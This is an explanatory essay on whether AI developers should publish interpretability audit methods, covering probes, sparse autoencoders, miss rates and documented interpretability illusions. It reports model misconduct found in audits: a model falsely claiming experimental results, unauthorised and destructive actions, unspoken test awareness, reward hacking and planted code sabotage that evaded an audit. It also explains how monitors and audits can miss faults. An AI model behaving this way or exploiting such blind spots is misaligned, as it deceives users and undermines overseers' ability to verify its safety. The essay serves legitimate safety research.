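# Scientific costs of unpublished AI safety audit methods

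## What an interpretability audit claims and what secrecy hides

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, test each model before they release it. In most of these tests, testers study the model's behaviour by giving it a task and looking at what it writes or does. In an interpretability audit, researchers examine the model's internal workings to find out whether it has dangerous goals or behaviours that its outputs may not reveal. A developer can cite a clean audit, one in which researchers report no problem, as one reason to think a release is safe.

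Some researchers want developers to keep the methods for interpretability audits secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. But secrecy harms the science, because outsiders cannot review, repeat or test a method they cannot see, and interpretability has a record of convincing findings that failed once somebody ran the right check. The extent of the harm depends on what the developer withholds and on how much a clean audit establishes.

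### Reading a model's internals

A language model handles text in short pieces called tokens. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and passes it to the next layer. These lists, called activations, contain what the model has computed about the text so far, but the numbers aren't labelled with what they mean. Single neurons, the units that produce the numbers, rarely match a concept that a person would recognise, according to *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

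The simplest tool for reading activations is a probe. Researchers collect activations from labelled texts, such as honest and deceptive statements, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier is usually linear. It multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight, adds the products and a constant *b*, and classifies the text as deceptive if the total, *w·h + b*, is greater than zero. The weights *w* and the constant *b* are set during training. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) lists probes trained to detect factual falsehoods, lies in role-play, strategic deception, harmful code and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off). Each of these probes gives a yes-or-no result, so a probe might indicate that a model has a goal its developers did not intend without identifying the goal.

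High accuracy on labelled examples is also limited evidence of how a model works. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a probe can detect information that a model encodes but doesn't use in later computation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that probes have even recovered information accurately from randomised representations.

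A probe can find only what its builders thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to pick out concepts without labels. It takes an activation *x* of *N* numbers, converts it into a longer list *f* of *M* numbers, and then rebuilds *x* from *f*. In a common version, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*f*‖₁

where *x̂* is the rebuilt activation and the second term charges a price, set by *λ*, for every entry of *f* that is not zero. The price forces the network to describe each activation with only a few active entries, and those few often correspond to something a person can name. Each entry is called a feature. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe the whole set as a dictionary of concepts. To name a feature, researchers read the passages on which it is most active. Some have automated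 this step: software writes a description of the feature and then checks whether the description predicts activity on new text, a procedure that *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) summarises. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's methods for examining its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists features with names such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

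Such a name is a hypothesis about what the feature does. Lee and colleagues point out that changing one feature often alters several behaviours at once, and that several different features can seem to drive the same behaviour. Intervention gives better evidence. In the 2025 work, Anthropic trained a model to exploit the supposed errors of an automated grader, including a liking for chocolate in any recipe. Features about grader errors were active while the model wrote a chocolate omelette recipe. The researchers switched those features on and off and found that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

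### From readings to a clean audit

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes the steps from readings of a model's activations to a verdict. Monitoring software first flagged transcripts that looked concerning. A Claude model acting as investigator then examined them with a natural language autoencoder, a newer tool that converts an activation into an English description. The investigator searched for places where the internal reading differed from what the audited model had written or went beyond it. Claude sorted the findings into patterns, which people then reviewed.

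In one coding session the model reported that its new strategy "wins decisively" in its runs, although it could not run code. The tool's descriptions at those words included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". In another pattern, the model internally treated its surroundings as fake and as an opening for an unauthorised action, and took the action. Anthropic considered the patterns consistent with earlier models and found none of them to be "indicators of significant misalignment concerns", where misalignment means goals or behaviour that conflict with what the developer intended.

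The verdict therefore depended on the tool, on a judgement about seriousness, and on a sample of activations that all came from an early snapshot of the model. To weigh it, a reader would need to know how often the tool misdescribes an activation and how often the investigator overlooks a reading that matters. Anthropic has also published unflattering readings. It reported that the earlier Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive.

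The audit's verdict becomes part of a larger argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely with four considerations: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the particular training processes used, and the alignment assessment, which is the kind of assessment that includes internal readings. A mistaken clean audit would weaken one of these four. Anthropic did not rely heavily on interpretability for Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for that model says the company was "further reassured" by what it calls a limited amount of interpretability work on recent models.

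Audits may have to rely more on interpretability in future. Of Anthropic's recent models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which the company released in November 2026, remarked most often that they might be in a test. The company said this makes it harder to predict how they will act in real use, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If good behaviour in a test becomes weaker evidence, internal readings and their error rates matter more. Outside evaluations do not necessarily supply the missing evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested the same model before release, but its summary covers the automation of AI research and expressly leaves aside whether the model has particular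 alignment properties.

### Why some want the methods withheld

A model that developers train against a known test may learn to pass it without becoming safe, even if no one means to cheat. If a developer runs a deception probe on twenty candidate versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest score, that version may be the most honest of the twenty, or it may deceive in a way the probe does not detect. Anthropic calls this "Goodharting", after the rule that a measure loses its value once people aim at it, and says that it neither trains nor repeatedly adjusts its models against its outermost layer of monitoring and auditing. An audit method that a developer deliberately keeps out of training and development is a held-out method. Advocates of secrecy would also keep it from the public, because a published description can end up in later models' training data and other developers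 can tune their models against it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes a related danger for tests of outputs, which is that a developer who knows about the test can correct the model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. How much less informative tests become once they are published is an empirical question.

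Holding a method out of training is a separate decision from leaving it unpublished. When Anthropic uses public test sets in its alignment evaluations, it excludes them from training with canary strings, distinctive marker text that lets a developer find and remove a document. A public test can therefore be kept out of training if the developer does the filtering and circulating copies keep the marker. A written account of how an audit method works is harder to filter because other people will paraphrase it.

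### Five things a developer can keep secret

An unpublished method is one whose design, code or validation results outsiders cannot see. Validation means testing a method on cases whose true answer is known, in order to measure how often it errs. For audits this usually requires planted faults, hidden behaviours that researchers train into a test model on purpose so that they can score auditors on finding them. Calling a method "secret" leaves open which of five things the developer is withholding:

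- **Its existence.** Outsiders do not know that the developer runs such an audit at all.
- **Its design.** They know of the audit but cannot learn what it measures or how it turns a measurement into a verdict.
- **Its code.** They have a description but cannot run the program or check that it matches the description.
- **Its validation results.** They cannot learn how often the method missed known faults or raised false alarms.
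- **Its test cases.** They cannot see the particular prompts, transcripts or planted faults.

In practice developers mix these. Anthropic names an evaluation called Minimal-LinuxBench, explains roughly what it measures and discusses the model's performance on it, but has not published the evaluation itself. The document that describes it also has redactions, some to limit misuse and some to protect commercial information. Anthropic made the redacted text available to its technical staff and an internal stress-testing team, and committed to showing it to some external reviewers and asking them whether the redactions were appropriate. Developers may also describe a test but withhold its results. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that both Google and Anthropic had done this in their model documentation.

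The update on Mythos Preview also reports how Anthropic tested its training monitors on known reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high training score without doing the task properly. The monitors caught about 90% of them, and the update describes the kinds they missed. The figure applies to monitors of training transcripts and can't be carried over to an interpretability audit, but publishing it shows that a developer can disclose error rates without releasing the test cases.

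Scientists have three ordinary ways to catch a bad method, and each uses different items from the list. In peer review, independent specialists judge whether the design could support the conclusion and whether the validation results do support it. In replication, people independent of the original authors repeat the study. In a control test, researchers check whether the method would give the same impressive answer where it should not, or whether a much simpler method would do as well.

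| If the developer withholds | Peer review | Replication | Control tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Cannot start | Cannot start | Cannot start |
| Design | Has nothing to judge | Cannot rebuild the method | Outsiders can only guess which control fits |
| Code | Possible, but may miss errors in the program | Possible if the design is detailed enough to rebuild | Need a running copy or a faithful rebuild |
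| Validation results | Cannot judge accuracy | Has no original figure to compare | Still possible, with fresh results |
| Test cases | Possible with a fair description of them | Possible with equivalent new cases | Possible, since testers can build their own |

Anthropic's 2025 exercise shows what a control test can do. One team of auditors found the incriminating training documents by searching the features of a sparse autoencoder, which took a single researcher 90 minutes. The team appeared to have extracted knowledge that the model was concealing. The researchers then used the same prompt in an ordinary semantic search of the training data and found such documents equally well, although for the chocolate omelette the search failed and the features worked. They needed the method's design, the prompt and the data to make this comparison. An outsider who knew only that the team had succeeded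 would have had no reason to doubt that it had extracted concealed knowledge.

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability can count as a form of evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Secret test cases undermine that standard least, because other people can write new ones, while a hidden design undermines it greatly. Casper and colleagues argue that readers cannot properly interpret an audit's results without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. For someone who only wants to know how to interpret a clean audit, however, a number from the validation results matters most.

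### What a clean audit is worth

That number is the miss rate, the share of faulty models that an audit passes as clean. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what it does. Let *p* be the share of models that are faulty, *m* the miss rate, and *a* the share of sound models that the audit wrongly flags. Then

P(faulty | clean) = *pm* / [*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)]

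In an invented example, 10% of models are faulty and the audit wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Of 1,000 models, 900 are sound, and 810 of those pass. If the audit misses 10% of faulty models, 10 of the 100 faulty ones also pass, so 10 of the 820 models that pass are faulty, or about 1.2%. If it misses 70%, 70 faulty models pass, and the share is 70 in 880, or about 8%. The risk before the audit was 10%, so a pass cuts it to roughly an eighth with the lower miss rate but reduces it only slightly with the higher one.

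The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another, expresses the same thing. With a 10% miss rate, a sound model is nine times as likely as a faulty one to pass (0.9 against 0.1). With a 70% miss rate it is only about 1.3 times as likely, and at 90% the two are equally likely to pass, so a clean audit carries no information. False alarms matter less here. With a 10% miss rate, wrongly flagging 30% of sound models instead of 10% would raise the chance that a passing model is faulty only from the earlier 1.2% to about 1.6%.

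An outsider can form some view of *p* from public evidence about how models behave. The miss rate is a property of the method, and an outsider who cannot learn it cannot tell whether 1.2% or 8% applies, because the clean audit would be worded the same way in both cases.

One cannot safely assume that the miss rate is low. By April 2026 Anthropic had run four exercises testing its alignment audits on deliberately misaligned models. In the most recent, the model introduced bugs into code, but only after working across several sessions with the same memory file, and the audit did not detect this behaviour. The exercise does not give a miss rate for interpretability, because the designers chose a behaviour that was hard to detect by auditing and tested the audit as a whole. Four exercises would also be too few to estimate one. An audit with a true miss rate of 53% would still catch four planted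 faults out of four about one time in twenty. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10% would take 29 successes without a failure, and the result would cover only faults resembling the planted ones.

False assurance is confidence beyond what the measured error rates support. A secret method can produce it even if the method is perfectly accurate. Suppose a developer has privately measured a miss rate of 5% on a large and varied set of planted faults. Its staff may then have good grounds for confidence in a clean audit. Members of the public who felt the same confidence would be right, but they would be relying on the developer's word, and they would feel just as confident if the miss rate were 70%. The developer's staff can also have false assurance if they never measured the rate, or measured it on faults that were too easy to find.

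## Interpretability findings that later tests overturned

Developers can be wrong about a model even when they examine it honestly, because a method can give a convincing result for reasons that have little to do with the model. An interpretability illusion is a convincing account of a model's internals that fails a proper control test. Researchers have published several cases since 2018, which can be used to test the argument against secrecy. If outsiders found the illusions and needed details of the methods to find them, secrecy would have left the illusions in place. The argument is weaker if the people who created the methods found the illusions themselves, or easily could have.

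### Saliency maps and scrambled networks

The earliest case concerns image classifiers, networks that name the object in a photograph. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to the network's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the score for an answer such as "bird" would change if a pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative values while working backwards through the network. Researchers often judged such maps by eye, and a map that traced the bird in a photograph looked like evidence that the network had recognised the bird by its shape.

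In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this inference by replacing the network's trained weights with random values, layer by layer from output to input, and redrawing the map after each step. A network with random weights cannot recognise birds, so a map that explains recognition should change. The plain gradient and GradCAM maps did change. The maps from guided backpropagation, and from Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM, stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised.

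"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the labels on the training images, so a network could only memorise them. The network reached more than 95% accuracy on its training images and did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation nevertheless marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer.

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without using a trained model, and the bird's outline in them came from the photograph. Two other methods gave mixed results. The bird stayed visible in their maps after several rounds of scrambling, but the pattern of positive and negative values lost all correlation with the original almost immediately. A later review, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), counts only two methods that fully passed. Passing doesn't prove that a method's explanations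 are good. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the check as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet.

Most of the testers worked at Google Brain, and the two methods that failed came from other groups. The testers needed the published formulas, standard networks and public image collections, but not the inventors' cooperation. Other people had begun to rely on the methods by then. For example, Adebayo and colleagues cite a system that used guided backpropagation to detect shadows in ultrasound images.

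### A neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google Research looked for meaningful neurons in BERT, an early Google language model, using the common method of reading the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the final layer responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, its top sentences described someone taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

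To find out how common this was, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from the top of a neuron's ranking or from a random draw. Two annotators both saw a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons but only 4 of 29 random sets, so they were not imagining the patterns. However, each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four text collections. The annotators also agreed on a pattern for 27 of 33 randomly chosen directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of neurons. A readable pattern therefore did not show that a neuron was a special unit of meaning.

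Part of the explanation is that each collection of sentences occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, separate enough that a simple classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from. Sentences that lie close together in that space also tend to have similar content. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to share a topic, and the topic depends on the collection.

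Researchers studying BERT ran pilot experiments on one collection of sentences that suggested clear meanings for many neurons, but many of those meanings disappeared when they tried to confirm them on another collection. The work required BERT's public weights and about 625,000 sentences from public sources. Newer tools have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing requests that researchers had identified from text in a chat format, and that failed to generalise when the same model processed ordinary web text.

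### Changing behaviour through a dormant pathway

Interventions usually give better evidence than readings, but an intervention can also create the effect that it seems to reveal.

In activation patching, researchers save an activation while a model runs on one input and insert it while the model runs on another. If the model then answers as though it had read the first input, the patched component seems to hold the relevant information. Distributed alignment search, a method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, uses training to find a direction within a component along which a patch changes the answer in the intended way. When this succeeds, researchers would naturally conclude that the model stores the information along that direction.

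Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show with a tiny network how this reading can fail. The network turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers and then into an output *y*:

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*),  *y* = 0·*h*₁ + 2·*h*₂ + 1·*h*₃ = *x*

The number *h*₁ carries the input but has no effect on the output. The number *h*₂ could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only *h*₃ does any work. Now suppose that a researcher patches from another input *x′* along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂. The two inputs differ along that direction only because of *h*₁, but the patch writes the difference into both numbers. The hidden numbers become

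((*x* + *x′*)/2, (*x′* − *x*)/2, *x*)

and the output is 2·(*x′* − *x*)/2 + *x* = *x′*. The patch has worked perfectly, although the network never uses this direction to pass on its input.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, an open language model. In their task, a sentence mentions Mary and John, John gives something to somebody, and the model has to supply "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that one component of layer 8 contributed little to this task. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction in that component for the order of the two names. Patching along this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name on average. If the direction were genuine, removing the portion of it that cannot reach the output should have made no difference, but the figure fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole component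 did not weaken the preference at all.

The same method did well in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. There the patch removed 140.7% of the preference, meaning it typically reversed the preference, and the figure was still 127.5% after the same correction. The critics objected to treating a successful patch as sufficient evidence of where a model stores something, not to subspace patching altogether.

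Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the method, dispute the diagnosis in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, calling these effects facts about a network's geometry rather than illusions. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so even a genuine direction will usually contain a portion that cannot affect the output. They apply the critics' check to *h*₃ in the tiny network, with *x* = 1 and *x′* = 5. Patching along *h*₃ gives an output of 5. Once they remove the portion without effect, the output is 1.8, only a fifth of the change from 1 to 5, so the check would count the one working direction as an illusion too.

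That result depends on the length of the patching direction. Makelov and colleagues define a patch along a direction of length one, but the portion that remains of *h*₃ is shorter. Rescaling it to length one brings the output back to 5, contrary to the prediction in a footnote to the reply that this would widen the gap. The misleading direction also gives 5 once the part with no effect is removed and the rest is rescaled, because a network with a single output has only one direction left after that removal. The tiny network can therefore illustrate a dormant pathway, but it can't show whether the check separates good directions from bad ones.

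The objections to the GPT-2 experiment are stronger. The patch in layer 8 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find anything. They also point out that the measure Makelov and colleagues prefer can exaggerate a patch's effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, that counts as a loss of about 50%, though the answer has not changed. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three such patches together would change the answer.

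Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar results to the critics. They changed the answer in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the layer 8 component, against the critics' 74.8% and 4.2%. They also thank the critics for comments on a draft. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) lists Geiger, who took part in the reply, as a co-author of the version that the critics presented at a conference in 2024. The exchange showed that a successful patch needs further evidence, though it did not overturn distributed alignment search.

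### Readable features in untrained models

Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into nameable features, underwent a version of the 2018 test in 2025. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) states the original claim in its title. The paper's evidence included automated scores for the written descriptions of features. The researchers checked these scores, for instance by recalculating them on randomly chosen text in case the strongest examples had inflated them.

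In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues at the University of Bristol trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. As a control, they also trained autoencoders on copies of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and a language model described each feature based on passages that activated it. Using only that description, the same model then judged whether highlighted words in other passages had activated the feature.

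In many settings the scores for trained and random models were close, and for the largest model the curves overlapped. The scoring method did not give high scores to everything, since scores dropped to about chance when the researchers fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word's usual representation.

A random network can produce readable features because the text going into it already has structure. The same word enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, and random layers preserve enough of this for an autoencoder to find it. In an untrained Pythia model, one feature responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers". Such features are easy to describe, so they score well. In trained models, features in later layers responded to more varied words, while those in random models still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only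 that a high average score doesn't establish that the features come from anything the model learned, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model intact. In one version they fixed the direction of every feature at random. In another they let the directions move only slightly from a random start, and in a third they fixed the patterns that decide when each feature becomes active. These versions should have scored much worse if the usual scores measured what an autoencoder had learned.

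| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of rebuilt activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row matters for audits because it concerns intervention. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features so that they could check which ones autoencoders found. In the more realistic of two settings, three of four leading autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of the true features, though they accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth found 43% in that setting and nearly all of them in the simpler one, so failure is not inevitable. But a researcher who saw only the 71% figure could not have told these outcomes apart.

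### The randomised-model control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a general statistical test. The title refers to a study from 2009 in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and obtained apparent brain responses from the standard analysis. The analysis had compared a great many small regions without correcting for the fact that some would match by chance. The paper proposes that researchers treat an explanation of a model as a statistical estimate, which comes with uncertainty and which they should test against explicit alternatives. The simplest alternative is that the network has learned nothing relevant. The test runs as follows:

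1. Choose a number that measures how well the explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Apply the method to the trained model and record the number.
3. Make *B* copies of the model with the same architecture and random weights.
4. Apply the whole method afresh to each copy, including any training of probes or autoencoders, and record the number each time.
5. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained model. If there are *k* of them, the p-value is (1 + *k*)/(1 + *B*).

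A small p-value means that a network without learned weights would rarely produce a result this good. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 copies, it is about 0.01.

The paper applies the test to probes that read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. Probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but none did clearly better than probes on 100 random copies of BERT. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers did. The other layers may still hold this information, since much of it is present in each word's representation before the first layer. The comparison with random copies measures what the network adds to its input, whereas the comparison with guessing also counts information already in the input.

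Another experiment retested the claim that language models develop an internal map of the world. Using only the word representations of a small Pythia model, a probe explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates of places. Passing those representations through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the final layers. The original claim held up, though much of the apparent map was already present in the word representations.

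The choice of random copy determines what the test can detect. Scrambling everything tests whether training mattered at all, while keeping the trained word representations tests whether the later layers added anything. Passing is, in the paper's words, "a low bar". A deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Suppose that a model copies its input into two places, *A* and *B*, and answers "yes" if either is on. Disabling either place shows that the other is sufficient, so two researchers could each run a sound experiment and still be wrong to report a single mechanism. Forcing *A* on while the input is off would expose the mistake, because the model would answer "yes" when an explanation based on *B* alone predicts "no".

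*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) proposes a way to report this kind of ambiguity to a regulator. Anyone filing a claim about a model's internal circuits would list every analysis a competent analyst could defend, run them all, and report the largest share that reach the same conclusion. They would also have to use published code to derive the claim from the circuit. The paper argues that circuit-level evidence does not hold up when the analysis varies in this way, but it tested only one model on one task.

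### Three standards for evidence

The illusions also help illustrate the three standards Lee and colleagues set for interpretability as a form of evaluation. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism across repeated runs, small changes and new kinds of input. It is predictive if it states in advance how the model will behave in untested conditions.

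Lee and colleagues give the example of a system that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, researchers cannot tell a neuron that responds to doctors from one that responds to men. Only the first reading suggests that the system infers gender from profession, which is a bias. To tell which reading is right, researchers need inputs for which the two predict different responses.

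| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models are networks that must reach their answers through expert-labelled concepts, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray. Attention maps show how strongly a model links each word to the others. No method meets all three standards. These ratings are a position paper's judgements, not measurements, and a "yes" in one column can mislead. For example, probes count as reproducible, but the experiment on film reviews shows that a probe can reproducibly detect sentiment even in networks that have learned nothing about it.

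### Would private checks have been enough?

Outsiders did not find all of these problems, and in most cases the people who found them were close to the methods.

| Case | Who ran the control | What they used |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Mostly Google researchers, testing methods from several groups | Published formulas, standard networks, public images |
| BERT neurons | The researchers whose own reading had failed | Public weights, four text collections |
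| Subspace patching | Outside critics, then the method's makers | The method's design, GPT-2's weights, an earlier analysis of the task |
| Autoencoder scores | Researchers who had built autoencoders of their own | Pythia's weights, public text, open-source software |

Three of the four researchers on the Bristol paper had already published new kinds of sparse autoencoder. Bolukbasi and colleagues discovered without outside help that their reading of BERT was wrong. A company with a secret method could have run any of these controls on its own, often with little compute. Each autoencoder in the 2026 study, for example, took about 12 hours to train on a single chip. The cases therefore do not support the claim that only publication can expose an illusion.

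One way a competent private check can fall short is that it may pass under the conditions in which insiders happen to run it. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic compared autoencoders on trained and random one-layer models, and the automated scores clearly separated the two. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random weights in their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. A private team that stopped after the one-layer test would have had a properly controlled result that was a poor guide to larger models. The team could have repeated the test on larger models, but would have had little reason to after the first test passed.

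Insiders may also see the same result as outsiders and not consider it a fault. The researchers who developed distributed alignment search reproduced the critics' numbers and attributed them to ordinary geometry. They may be right, but if the method had been private, their interpretation would probably have settled the matter, and nobody else could have checked either side's calculations.

Publication also let the controls spread. Heap and colleagues present their test as derived from the one for saliency maps, and *Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models change during training, cites both results as a reason for comparing a trained model with its own random starting point. Developers who keep their methods secret benefit too, because they can apply published controls privately. This helps most when the secret method resembles a public one. If the method is new, the developer's staff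 may have to invent the right control themselves, as Makelov and colleagues did when they separated the part of a direction that affects the output from the part that does not.

The testers needed to know how the method worked and have a model to run it on, which could be a small open one. None of them needed the original researchers' private test cases. If the method's design had been kept secret, no one outside the original team could have tested it.

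The Bristol group's test, however, came 16 months after the sparse autoencoder paper, which was published in September 2023. A developer that published an audit method on the day it released a model could not have counted on outsiders to find an illusion in time to affect the release. Publication would have helped later audits and anyone who still relied on the earlier one.

The share of discoveries made by insiders is also hard to interpret because the record is incomplete. Companies may have found and fixed many illusions without telling anyone, which would make private checking look worse than it is. They may also be using methods with illusions that nobody has found. The BERT case is public only because the researchers chose to write up their own failure.

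## Natural language autoencoders: used in audits first, published later

Private checks on a secret method rarely leave a public record, but natural language autoencoders, which convert activations into English, have a dated history from before and after their publication. Anthropic used them in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, whose system cards came out in February and April 2026. It published the method on 7 May, along with training code and ready-made versions for several open models, and by July outsiders had published tests of it. Anthropic had promised publication in both system cards, so this was a delay and not a policy of secrecy. Still, for about three months the public had conclusions from a tool that nobody outside Anthropic could examine.

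### What readers knew before May

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the tool an "activation oracle". It said it had trained an early copy of the model to take in an activation and write 256 tokens about what the activation meant. It left the training procedure to "forthcoming work". The description included no error rate and no warning that the text could be wrong.

An attentive reader of the card could have suspected that the explanations sometimes invented details. The card printed one explanation next to its source text, the opening of a couplet: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." The explanation misquoted this as "He saw a carrot and quickly grabbed it" and also quoted "Limericks, anyone? Practice your writing!", which appears nowhere in the source. Its suggestion that the model expected a rhyme about a rabbit was sensible. But a single example could not show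 whether such inventions were rare.

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic renamed the tool an "activation verbalizer" and described its training as unsupervised, meaning it did not rely on labelled answers. This time it warned that the tool may confabulate, or invent details. It regarded consistent mentions of a concept in the explanations, especially at several tokens, as "solid evidence" that the concept was present in the activations. It again gave no error rate and postponed describing the training procedure.

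Readers of the two descriptions therefore knew that the tool existed and what its inputs and outputs were. They did not have the code or the validation results, and they could not tell what the training had rewarded.

### How the tool works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, supplied the missing design. The tool consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

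1. Researchers run text through the model under study and record the activation *h* at one token, from a middle or late layer.
2. The verbalizer takes *h* in place of a word and writes an explanation of it.
3. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the original activation.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*, and rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to a close match.

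The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 means that the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means perfect recovery. Anthropic's tools for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so training starts with a preliminary stage. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to write these guesses and the reconstructor to read them, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4 before the main training began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this stage introduces unknown biases and that they did not study it carefully.

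The score does not require explanations to be true. Suppose that an activation is a single number, +1 for passages about dogs and −1 for passages about bread, and that the two are equally common. If the verbalizer writes "about ships" for every dog passage and "about chess" for every bread passage, the reconstructor learns that "ships" means +1 and "chess" means −1. It then recovers every activation and the score is 1, although every explanation is false. If the verbalizer instead always writes "this is a piece of text", every explanation is true, but the reconstructor can do no better than output the average, and the score is 0. A high score means only that this particular reconstructor can recover the activation from the text.

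Anthropic's researchers saw something similar in some early runs without the preliminary stage, where the explanations became garbled while the score went up.

### What the Mythos Preview audit took from it

The audit relied most heavily on the tool to measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model suspects this but its output never mentions it, its good behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems.

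Anthropic ran automated audits of Mythos Preview using simulated scenarios, and removed transcripts in which the scenario mentioned evaluation or monitoring. It applied the verbalizer at the colon after the word "Assistant", where the model often stores information about its coming reply, and graded the explanations for signs that the model thought it was being tested. Of the model's turns, 83.0% showed no evaluation awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness. In most of the turns that showed awareness, the model didn't mention it in its own writing. As a control, Anthropic ran the same check on 465 transcripts of internal coding work, where seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%, showed unspoken awareness.

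The gap is too large to be noise, but it has more than one possible explanation. The audit scenarios included an impending shutdown, a darknet sale of enriched uranium and a customer who might be suicidal, whereas the control was everyday programming. If the verbalizer associated dramatic passages with safety tests, it would produce the same gap even if Mythos Preview did not suspect it was being tested. Anthropic noted part of this problem, saying false signs of awareness could be more common in high-stakes use than in coding.

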